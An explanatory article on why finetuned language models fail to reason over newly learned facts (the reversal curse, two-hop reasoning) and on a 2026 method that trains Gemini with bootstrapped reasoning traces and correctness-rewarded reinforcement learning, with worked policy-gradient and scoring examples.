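# Using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason over facts learned in finetuning

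## Why can a finetuned model know a fact and fail to use it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text. They may then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, such as adding facts that the pretraining text lacked. The finetuned model can usually repeat the new facts when asked. Questions that require it to infer something from those facts are much harder, and it may fail on them even if it can repeat every fact correctly.

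One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used it to train a finetuned model to write out relevant facts before answering. The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, also called chain of thought or thinking. Their training used a correctness reward, which scores the final answer and not the steps in the trace. The case for such training rests on earlier experiments, going back to 2023, on what finetuned models can and cannot do with their facts.

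### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Suppose the finetuning documents state that gruds are a type of abme and that abmes are rony. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses these nonsense words in place of "dogs", "mammals" and "warm-blooded". No pretraining text mentions gruds, so whatever the model can say about them must come from the finetuning.

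After finetuning, the model can answer "What type of thing is a grud?" even though the prompt doesn't mention abmes. The fact that gruds are abmes is now in-weights, meaning that training has stored it in the parameters and the prompt doesn't contain it. We could instead put the two sentences in the prompt before the question, without changing the parameters. Using information from the prompt is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the sentences stay there.

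Two further statements follow from the documents, though no document contains them. The first is that gruds are rony, which follows by syllogism from both facts, joined at their common term, abmes. Much of the literature calls a question that requires joining two facts this way a two-hop question, and calls the common term the bridge entity. The second is that abmes include gruds, which is a reversal of a single fact. Statements of both kinds are implied facts, and latent generalization means answering correctly about implied facts after training only on the stated ones.

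The term "latent learning" comes from psychology. Hugh Blodgett in 1929 and Edward Tolman in 1948 described rats that had wandered through a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, ignoring the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food, so they had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models mostly lack this ability. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". We can ask it whom Plato taught or, in reverse, who taught Aristotle, each with or without the sentence in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues predict that the model will fail only on the reversed question without the sentence. A fair test needs all four cases, because success on the other three shows that the model did learn the fact and can turn a sentence around.

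### The reversal curse

The best-known demonstration is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, which made 900 documents per group. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be reversed. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 models on all three groups, then tested them on the first two with prompts that were not in the training data.

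The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first prompts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first ones, though exact matching is a harsh way to score a long description. In the opposite direction, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%. A model might have learned a little about the reverse order without producing a correct answer, so the researchers also looked at probabilities. Given a description from the name-first group, the finetuned models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same data. The result did not change with other training settings, a Llama model, or a dataset grown from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

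Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. In cases drawn from a list of 1,000 celebrities, it named the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because outsiders don't know which sentences GPT-4 saw in training, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, models easily reverse a fact when the forward statement is in the prompt.

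In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues finetuned six open chat models on the same invented celebrities and asked the reversed question in two formats. On facts trained with the name first, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when they had to produce the name, and between 65% and 78% when they chose from four names, where guessing would score 25%. So the stored fact does help with the reversed question when the right name is among the options. But on facts trained with the description first, the models stayed close to guessing with four options, though they could produce the names without options at least 84% of the time. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in backward recall.

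### The same documents, learned in two ways

Berglund and colleagues had noted only in passing that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In May 2025, Lampinen and colleagues compared finetuning and prompting systematically. They either finetuned a model on a set of facts or put the same facts in its prompt, then asked the same questions. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts prompts long enough to hold a whole training set. They scored the model by which of several candidate answers it assigned the highest probability, without listing the candidates in the prompt.

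They had four sets of facts:

- The celebrity data from the reversal curse experiment, with 3,600 training examples.
- One hundred unconnected comparisons between nonsense things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), each repeated in ten training examples.
- Sixty-nine unconnected syllogisms in nonsense words.
- A "semantic structure" of 110 animal and object categories with their properties and relations, copied from the real world but renamed, and written up as 2,200 short encyclopedia-like articles.

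Gruds and abmes come from the articles, which state every fact needed to answer the test questions. The questions cover reworded training facts (to check whether the model learned the facts), reversals, syllogisms, and categories for which the articles give only the parent category.

On the celebrity data, the model got nearly all reversals correct when the documents were in the prompt, but almost none after finetuning. Guessing among the four names would give 25%. The finetuned model scored below that because it always preferred the names that training had required it to produce, whatever the description said. Some of the failure is therefore a bias towards certain outputs rather than ignorance of the reversed fact. Before finetuning, the model scored near chance, so the answers had not leaked into pretraining.

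The prompt's advantage was smaller on the other datasets. It was still noticeable on the nonsense comparisons, but may have been weaker there because unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use. Replacing the names in the celebrity dataset with nonsense also reduced in-context performance. On the simple syllogisms, finetuning alone beat chance, and in-context learning did much better. A finetuned model can get some syllogisms right by association, since sentences that link X to Y and Y to Z make a sentence linking X to Z more likely, but for most syllogistic forms association gives wrong answers.

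The most interesting exception was the semantic structure, where finetuning alone generalized to some reversals at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may infer these answers from other facts in the structure, without reversing anything. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, and it could infer that eagles are a type of bird because wings are associated with birds. A high reversal score therefore doesn't show that a model can reverse facts unless the training facts rule out such inferences. In-context learning still did better than finetuning on these reversals and on the syllogisms, but it brought almost no gain on the categories with only one stated fact.

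For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the finetuning documents, because long prompts caused interference and the documents overlapped. Finetuning thus had more text to learn from and still did worse. The advantage of in-context learning does not hold for every model, however. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse from the prompt than after plain finetuning on some tests, including syllogisms. A remedy that relies on in-context learning therefore requires a model that already has that skill.

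### Why it could help to write the facts down

A finetuned model can recall a fact in the direction in which it learned it, and a capable model can combine facts in its prompt. A reasoning trace connects these two abilities, because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for later tokens. If asked whether gruds are rony, the model can first recall and write that gruds are a type of abme. With "abme" now in the context, it can then recall and write that abmes are rony. It can draw the conclusion from these two sentences through in-context learning. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the aim of their method as bringing in-weights knowledge into the context of the trace. The same process does not work for reversing a single fact, because no training sentence goes from abmes to gruds.

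Some support comes from experiments in which the model is given the relevant fact instead of having to recall it. For *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) from scratch on 20,000 invented relations and all but 200 of their reversals. The models failed almost completely on the missing 200, but did very well on them when the researchers added the relevant training document to the context, along with some irrelevant ones. The researchers guaranteed that the right document was there (an "oracle" arrangement), and a model that must recall facts from its own weights has no such guarantee. The improvement also depended on training examples that showed a relation and its reversal side by side. Without them, the model with the added documents reached only about 12%.

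*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested the effect of the reasoning trace itself. It used 693 invented triplets, each made of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing, and the two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the triplets, the finetuning data contained the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the model was tested on the two-hop questions. Because every fact was fictional, the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

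All four models in the experiment (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They answered the new two-hop questions with good accuracy when they used a reasoning trace. When told to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 direct answers of exactly this form. In the two open models, where answer probabilities could also be measured, the correct answer was about as likely as an answer taken at random from another question. Training the first facts into the lower layers of the network and the second facts into higher ones did not help, and neither did an extra training signal that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally.

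Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among facts about ten other families. It could also do so when only one of the two facts was new. In that experiment, finetuning linked fictional people to real things, for example a person to a favorite programming language, and the question asked for something the model already knew about the language, such as its creator. Direct accuracy averaged about 20%. This is low, but no shortcut could have produced it, so language models can sometimes chain two facts without writing out the intermediate step.

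Balesni and colleagues guess that the model's representation of an entity as an output may not match the one it needs as an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as something to output, but to look up Hay's birthplace it needs Hay as an input. A written trace removes the mismatch because the word "Hay" that the model outputs becomes part of its input.

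### What later work has changed

Research from 2026 mostly supports this guess and makes it more precise. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) finetuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. They answered 77% to 98% of the questions asking which entity two facts had in common, where the answer was something they had already learned to say. Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, adding no information, and accuracy on the chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper bounds because they come from the layers that worked best, but they show that much of the missing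 knowledge was in the network, where the rest of the computation could not use it.

Small transformers trained from scratch show similar results. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions. If the models had seen that fact only on its own, they stayed near chance. Looping, which runs the text through the same layers twice, largely removed the problem in their setting, but this fix may not be robust. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as real language models do, rather than only the answer. Standard and looped transformers then almost never answered correctly when the bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. With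 Zhang and Chen's own looped design, accuracy rose and then declined during training.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows that changing the finetuning can make a finetuned fact usable without a reasoning trace. Shi added a training term that pushes the model's internal state for a phrase such as "Kevin's favorite programming language" towards the original model's internal state for the word "Python". On the benchmark from Balesni and colleagues that mixes new and known facts, direct accuracy rose from 17% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The ceiling was about two thirds, measured by naming the real entity in the question. The method requires a bridge entity that the model knew before finetuning, because the original model's internal state for that entity is the training target, so it has no target for gruds and abmes or for Russ and Hay.

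The other half of the argument, that models combine facts well once the facts are in context, also needs qualification. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested large open models on chains of real-world facts with reasoning switched off. Three leading models were right every time when the prompt contained the two facts they needed, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains. From memory, the same models were right 37% to 64% of the time, although they knew each fact separately. With four facts, accuracy from memory was at most 12%, and not every model was still reliable with the facts in the prompt. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Weaker models can fail even with a simple prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained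 on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on a two-hop question stated in seven short sentences, where guessing gives 33%. Most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added. A reasoning trace is therefore most likely to help when a capable model recalls the few facts that matter and works through them in short steps.

Models do not reliably recall facts step by step just because they are prompted to. When Balesni and colleagues removed the step-by-step examples from the finetuning data for Llama 3 8B, the model learned the single facts as well as before, but its accuracy on two-hop questions with a chain of thought fell sharply. Dai and colleagues found that prompting their finetuned models for a chain of thought recovered much less than moving the representations did. Recalling the right facts at the right moment seems to be a separate skill, which a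 model can lack even when it has all the facts. Chaudhry and colleagues set out to train this skill.

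## How is a model trained to reason over facts in its own weights?

Chaudhry and colleagues started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that could already write a reasoning trace before answering, and trained it in three stages. The first, knowledge acquisition, puts new facts into the weights by supervised finetuning, which trains a model to predict a given text. The second, bootstrapping, finetunes the model on a few example traces. The third, reinforcement learning with the correctness reward, trains the model on traces it writes itself.

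### Adding the facts without damaging the model

The main experiment uses a simpler version of the renamed animals and objects that include gruds and abmes. Chaudhry and colleagues built a small tree of seven categories and copied it 50 times under new invented names, giving 350 categories. They kept the trees small because a question such as "What do abmes include?" can have many correct answers, and their scoring checks for all of them. They wrote up the facts as 7,140 Wikipedia-style documents, along with question-and-answer pairs that show the model the format of the test. They made another 7,140 documents from a second knowledge structure with different names and partly different properties. The model learns both sets in this stage, but the later stages use only the first, so the researchers can use the second to test whether the skill carries over to other facts.

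Finetuning on new facts can make a model worse at writing out answers, which is a problem for a method that depends on long reasoning traces. In *InstructReplay* (2026), small models that had been good at following instructions gave much shorter responses after such finetuning. Their scores collapsed on benchmarks that require a written answer but barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires no writing. Adding about ten thousand general instructions to the training data, each answered by the original model, largely prevented this damage. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), mixing in pretraining data also greatly reduced forgetting.

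As a similar precaution, Chaudhry and colleagues also trained Gemini on the base model's own instruction and reasoning data during knowledge acquisition, and put a task description at the start of each new document.

### What the teacher writes

Chaudhry and colleagues set aside ten questions about the first knowledge structure for bootstrapping. A teacher model with the relevant facts and correct answers in its prompt wrote reasoning traces for these questions as though it were working out the answers from memory. The researchers discarded traces that did not reach the correct answer and finetuned Gemini on the rest.

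The central rule in the teacher's several pages of instructions is that a trace always has a current focus, and the teacher may recall only facts whose subject is that focus. The focus starts as the subject of the question. In one example, when the focus is France, the teacher may recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark in France. The two facts contain nearly the same information, but the subject of the second is the Eiffel Tower.

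When a recalled fact mentions something new, the focus can move to it. For example, if the question is what property gruds have and a recalled fact about gruds mentions abmes, the focus can move to abmes.

Some answers can't be reached by following a chain of facts from the subject of the question. Suppose the question is "What do abmes include?" and the only fact with abmes as its subject is that they are rony. The teacher must guess and verify. It starts with a broader question, such as which kinds of animal it can recall, and checks the candidates one at a time. When it reaches gruds, it may recall that gruds are a type of abme, because gruds are now the focus, which confirms the guess.

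The teacher must also make mistakes on purpose. In each trace, it should make more than one false statement, often confidently, and then correct it using another recalled fact. Before accepting an answer, it should look for further facts that support it. A model will recall some facts from its weights incorrectly, so it helps to train it on traces that recover from errors. However, finetuning on these traces also trains the model to write the false statements.

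Finally, the trace must sound like someone thinking aloud. The teacher may not mention its instructions, the text it was given or the fact that it knows the answer, and it writes "I recall" when it is actually reading from that text. It also may not write "Ah yes!" before a correct guess, because a phrase that appears only before correct guesses would reveal that the writer knew the answer.

### Why the teacher recalls in one direction only

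The teacher can read the facts in its prompt in either direction, but Gemini has to recall them from its weights, where the reversal curse applies. The problem also affects facts learned in pretraining. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, models pretrained on synthetic facts failed completely when they had to identify an entity from its attributes.

The focus rule limits the example traces to steps that the finetuned model has a chance of carrying out. If the teacher broke the rule and wrote "I recall that gruds are abmes" while thinking about abmes, finetuning would train Gemini to produce "gruds" when it can't recall that word from its weights. Gemini might then learn to invent facts and present them as recalled. Guess-and-verify also follows the rule, because it replaces a backward step with a guess and a forward step.

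The rule is only an approximation, because recall depends on which part of a fact came first in the training text, and that isn't always the grammatical subject. The subject usually does come first in English sentences, and exceptions are rare in short encyclopedic statements.

Experiments by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, support this picture of memory. They studied training methods that repair the reversal curse by hiding parts of a sentence and having the model fill them in. On all three datasets where they could run the test, reversal accuracy fell to 0% if the hidden part never included the answer to the reversed question. Even when reversal worked, the model's internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, as if it had stored two separate facts. A simple statistical classifier also couldn't find a consistent transformation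 from one to the other, although a more complicated transformation may exist. If this is also true of larger models, then longer reasoning won't help a model retrieve the reverse of a fact it learned in only one direction, because the reverse isn't stored.

### A teacher that knows the answer

A teacher that is given the correct answer can easily produce traces that end correctly, but their reasoning may be poor. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that sees the answer can justify it instead of deriving it. Telling the model to hide the answer made the wording less revealing but increased the answer's influence on the trace, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. The secrecy rules of Chaudhry and colleagues could have the same effect.

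In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote reasoning traces for the same problems with and without the answer in its prompt. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers in both cases, yet models trained on the traces written with the answer in the prompt did much worse. That result comes from domains such as mathematics and code, where the traces were the main training data. In the experiment with gruds and abmes, the traces cover only ten questions, and reinforcement learning follows.

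The example traces may not need to be very good if they only need to introduce some habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first finetuned Llama on example traces with these habits and then applied reinforcement learning, it matched or outperformed Qwen. Traces of placeholder text did not help, but traces with the right habits and wrong solutions worked as well as traces with correct ones.

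So the guessing, checking and correcting in the teacher's traces may matter more than whether the teacher honestly derived the answer. But Countdown requires almost no factual knowledge, and a false statement about a grud could do more harm than a wrong sum.

### How the reward changes the model

After bootstrapping, Gemini trains on 974 questions about the first knowledge structure. Some are about implied facts and others are about facts stated in the documents. The policy gradient is the usual way to turn a reward into a change in the parameters. Chaudhry and colleagues trace it to Williams's 1992 paper, *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

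Let x be the question, c the reasoning trace and y the final answer. The model gives each possible trace and answer a probability p(c, y | x), which depends on its parameters. Let r be the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. Training tries to increase the average reward J:

J = E[r] = Σ p(c, y | x) r

Here E means the average over everything the model might write in response to x, and Σ adds up all those possibilities. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the effect of a small increase in that parameter. The reward for a given answer is fixed, so changing the parameters changes only the probabilities:

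∇J = Σ r ∇p(c, y | x)

Nobody can add up all possible traces. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so we can replace ∇p with p ∇log p. This turns the sum back into an average, which we can estimate from a few samples:

∇J = E[r ∇log p(c, y | x)]

We can also subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the reward:

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇log p(c, y | x)]

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because the subtracted term is b Σ ∇p(c, y | x). The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This requires that b not depend on the output it is compared with. A baseline helps because training then makes an output more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Williams could not show mathematically which baseline is best, but reported a general belief that comparing rewards with past ones improves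 learning.

### One update with four traces

Suppose the model answers the question "What property do gruds have?" four times, and the correct answer is "rony". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. We use their mean as the baseline, so b = 0.5.

| Trace | What the model writes before its answer | r | r − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gruds are a type of abme. Abmes are rony. | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Gruds are a type of abme. (It then misremembers the property of abmes.) | 0 | −0.5 |
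| 3 | (It guesses a wrong property without recalling any fact.) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Gruds are a type of glon. Glons are rony. | 1 | +0.5 |

Write p₁ for the probability that the model gave to trace 1 and its answer, and so on. The estimated gradient is the average of the four terms:

¼ (0.5 ∇log p₁ − 0.5 ∇log p₂ − 0.5 ∇log p₃ + 0.5 ∇log p₄)

Training multiplies this by a small step size and adds the result to the parameters. Traces 1 and 4 become more likely, and traces 2 and 3 become less likely. (Each reward is part of the mean it is compared with, which bends the rule that b must not depend on the output. With four samples, this only shrinks the average update to three quarters of its proper size and leaves its direction unchanged.)

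The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace and answer, then:

∇log p(c, y | x) = ∇log p(w₁ | x) + ∇log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + ...

The factor r − b multiplies the whole sum, so every token in trace 1 gets the same weight of +0.5. If the trace began with "Okay, let's see", training would reinforce those words with the same weight as "abme".

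Traces 1 and 2 both begin with the true statement that gruds are a type of abme, with weights +0.5 and −0.5, so their contributions cancel. Trace 4 begins with a false statement and reaches the right answer by luck. No failed trace begins with that false statement, so nothing cancels its contribution. This update therefore reinforces the false statement and has no direct effect on the true one.

The method relies on such accidents averaging out over many samples. Suppose the model is right half the time overall, 70% of the time when it starts with the true statement, and 30% of the time when it starts with the false one. The average weight is then 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for the true statement and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the false one. If both statements led to the correct answer equally often, the correctness reward would not train the model to prefer the true one.

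Spreading one reward over a long text is a known weakness of this kind of training, and *CreditFilter* (2026) calls it the central open problem. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) gave more weight to tokens that had a larger effect on the probability of the final answer. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy in mathematics by an average of 3.6 percentage points across five models. The gain suggests that equal weights are workable but inefficient. Another option is to score every step, which usually requires human judgments or a separately trained model. This would be easier with invented facts, because the researchers have a complete list of the facts and could check each recalled sentence against it.

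### Some answers must already be right

If all four answers in the example had been wrong, every reward and the baseline would have been 0, and so would the update. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is true of Williams's method and several newer ones based on it. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly and we take K independent samples, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 16 samples all fail 18.5% of the time when p is 0.1, but only 0.3% of the time when p is 0.3. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the model could not do the task at all, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for all 156 steps.

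More sophisticated algorithms may not help a model that never succeeds at first. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to train a small Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model initially failed every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, nor did three methods meant to provide more feedback or encourage more varied attempts. The model learned the task when half the training problems used smaller networks, with five branches of five points. Networks with only two branches, or with branches only two points long, did not help, because the model could solve them with shortcuts that don't work on the large ones.

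Gemini can often answer questions about stated facts from the start, so these could serve as its easy problems. But it can answer them by recall, so on their own they may not teach it to link facts. The example traces make the model link facts and guess more often from the beginning, which lets the reward reinforce these behaviors.

The problem is worst for the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiment, which Chaudhry and colleagues used as a second test. If the documents always give a celebrity's name before the description, a model trained only to continue from the name may never learn to produce that name. They added 120 examples to knowledge acquisition in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset, with no description, so that each of the 120 names had some chance of coming up.

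With guess-and-verify, a model earns the reward far more often because it can try several names in each trace. A model that answers with one random name is right one time in 120, so eight samples all fail about 94% of the time. If it instead tries ten different names in each trace and always recognizes the right one, it is right one time in 12, and all eight samples fail only about half the time. These figures are rough, since real models don't guess evenly or check perfectly.

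The reinforcement learning questions for this dataset are about 30 celebrities whose documents always give the name first, and another 30 are kept for the test. Chaudhry and colleagues used fewer than five of the training celebrities to make the example traces. They also included questions that ask for facts in the same direction as the documents state them, so that the model would learn to answer these with little reasoning.

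### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The idea of rewarding a model's own successful reasoning predates today's reasoning models. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They finetuned the model on the reasoning traces that led to correct answers, used the improved model to write new traces, and repeated the cycle until performance stopped improving. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of finetuning from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one.

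Questions that the model always gets wrong contribute nothing to this cycle, so Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. If the model reached the answer, they added its reasoning to the training data without the hint. The final model added numbers of up to five digits correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a finetuned model 30 times its size.

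STaR is close to the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. Of the four traces above, it would finetune only on traces 1 and 4, so the model would learn nothing from its failures. Chaudhry and colleagues also keep updating the current model, so each new trace reflects what it has just learned. In STaR, the model writes its own traces from the start and may see hints in every round. For Gemini, a teacher with access to the facts and answers writes the first few traces, and after that the model has only the question and its own memory.

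Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether learning from the current model's attempts matters. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions whose answers it might have learned in pretraining. One round of finetuning on its own correct traces, much like one round of STaR without hints, raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 63.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 70.0%. Several rounds of finetuning might have narrowed the gap.

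### What the published recipe leaves out

Chaudhry and colleagues describe their reward as feedback on correctness but don't give a formula for it. They also don't say how they calculate the baseline, how many traces they sample per question, or how strongly they penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose these settings themselves.

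Ma and Hewitt's settings are roughly typical. They give a reward of 1 for an exact match with the correct answer, 0.5 if the response merely contains it, and 0 otherwise, and subtract 0.1 if the response doesn't mark the answer in the required format. They sample eight traces per question and use the traces' mean reward as the baseline. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

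The missing formula matters most for questions with several correct answers. A reward for naming any one type of abme would encourage the model to list as many guesses as possible. If the model had to name every type and nothing else, it would rarely get a reward early in training, so most samples would teach it nothing.

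## How much does it help on the facts used in reinforcement learning?

After the three stages of training, Chaudhry and colleagues asked Gemini new questions about the first knowledge structure. An improvement on these questions is an in-distribution gain, because the reinforcement learning questions came from the same structure. This makes the test easier than one on the second structure.

Reasoning traces helped most when the answer followed from a chain of stated facts. On pure reversals, they helped less than augmentation, which adds derived statements to the finetuning data.

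### Fifty small trees

The benchmark consists of the 50 seven-category trees with invented names. A question about what a category includes therefore has at most six right answers.

The 7,140 documents average about 20 per category across the 350 categories, and the 974 reinforcement learning questions average nearly three per category. If each of the ten bootstrapping questions is about a single tree, they cover at most ten of the 50 trees. The example traces can therefore show the model how to search its memory, but they can't teach it much about the facts.

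The test questions are hard to follow with nonsense words, so this example tree uses ordinary ones. Animals are divided into mammals and birds, mammals into dogs and cats, and birds into eagles and penguins. The text given to Gemini used only invented names.

### Five kinds of held-out answer

Each kind of test question has a valid answer that the documents never state. The documents give different information for each kind, so the way a model could work out the answer also differs.

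| Question type | What the documents state | Test question | Held-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogism | Dogs are a type of mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded. | What property do dogs have? | Warm-blooded |
| Non-strict reversal | Dogs are a type of animal. Animals include mammals. Mammals include dogs. | What do animals include? | Dogs |
| Strict reversal | Eagles are a type of bird. | What do birds include? | Eagles |
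| Category as subject | Penguins are a type of bird (the only fact about penguins). Birds have wings. | What do penguins have? | Wings |
| Category as target | Penguins are a type of bird (the only fact about penguins). | What do birds include? | Penguins |

For the syllogism, both steps (from dogs to mammals, and from mammals to warm-blooded) follow the direction in which the model learned the facts.

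The model can answer the non-strict reversal questions without reversing "dogs are a type of animal", because the documents also give the steps from animals to mammals and from mammals to dogs. A high score on these questions is therefore evidence of chaining.

The documents may contain other facts about eagles, but in a strict reversal no chain of facts leads from birds to eagles. The model has to either invert the one fact that links them or guess eagles and check the guess by recalling what eagles are.

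The last two types are category holdouts, in which the documents contain only one fact about a category, such as its parent. This limits how much the model can rely on association. The model may have read many things about dogs that are also true of other mammals, so it could connect dogs with warm blood without recalling that dogs are mammals. But it has read only one fact about penguins, so to answer that penguins have wings, it more or less has to use the facts that penguins are birds and that birds have wings. Category as subject is therefore a cleaner test of chaining than the ordinary syllogism.

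When the penguin is the target, the model has to use the same single fact in reverse. The question starts from birds and the model has to produce "penguins", as in a strict reversal but with even less information about the answer. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues scored all the inferences from the single fact together, so their score can't show whether both directions were hard or only one. The new benchmark usefully separates the two directions.

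These question types can be used to test the explanation behind the method. If a trace works by letting the model recall facts in the direction it was trained on and combine them, it should help with syllogisms, non-strict reversals and category as subject. It should help much less with strict reversals and category as target, where the model can only guess and check.

### Scoring a list of answers

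In the 2025 experiments, the model only had to prefer the right answer to several wrong ones, each of which was a correct answer for another category. Chaudhry and colleagues had the model write out every valid answer without a list of options and, except when testing in-context learning, without the documents. They sampled each token according to the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1.0), so the same question can get different answers on different attempts.

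This test is much harder because the model has to produce each name or property itself, avoid adding false ones, and stop at the right point. Guessing is also no longer useful, because a category name picked at random from 350 will almost always be wrong.

A list can be partly right, so there are several ways to score it:

- **Precision** is the share of the model's answers that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of the valid answers that the model gives.
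- **F1** combines the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.
- **Train recall** is recall counted only over the valid answers that the model met in training.
- **Held-out recall** is recall counted only over the valid answers that the documents leave out.
- **Pass@N** is the chance that at least one of N attempts gives exactly the right set, with nothing missing and nothing extra.

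There is also a yes-or-no score for whether the list contains the particular implied fact that the question was written to test.

Suppose the question is "What do dogs have?" and there are five valid answers. The documents state that dogs have tails, paws and fur. They also state that dogs are mammals and that mammals have lungs and warm blood, so these two answers are valid even though no document states them about dogs. The model answers "tails, paws, lungs, wings".

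Three of the model's four answers are correct, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. It found three of the five valid answers, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. The model gave two of the three stated answers, so train recall is 0.67, and one of the two implied answers, so held-out recall is 0.5. The exact-match score is 0 because the list includes one false answer and omits two valid ones.

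Now compare this with two other answers to the same question:

| The model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Train recall | Held-out recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, paws, lungs, wings | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tails, paws, fur | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Lungs, warm blood | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

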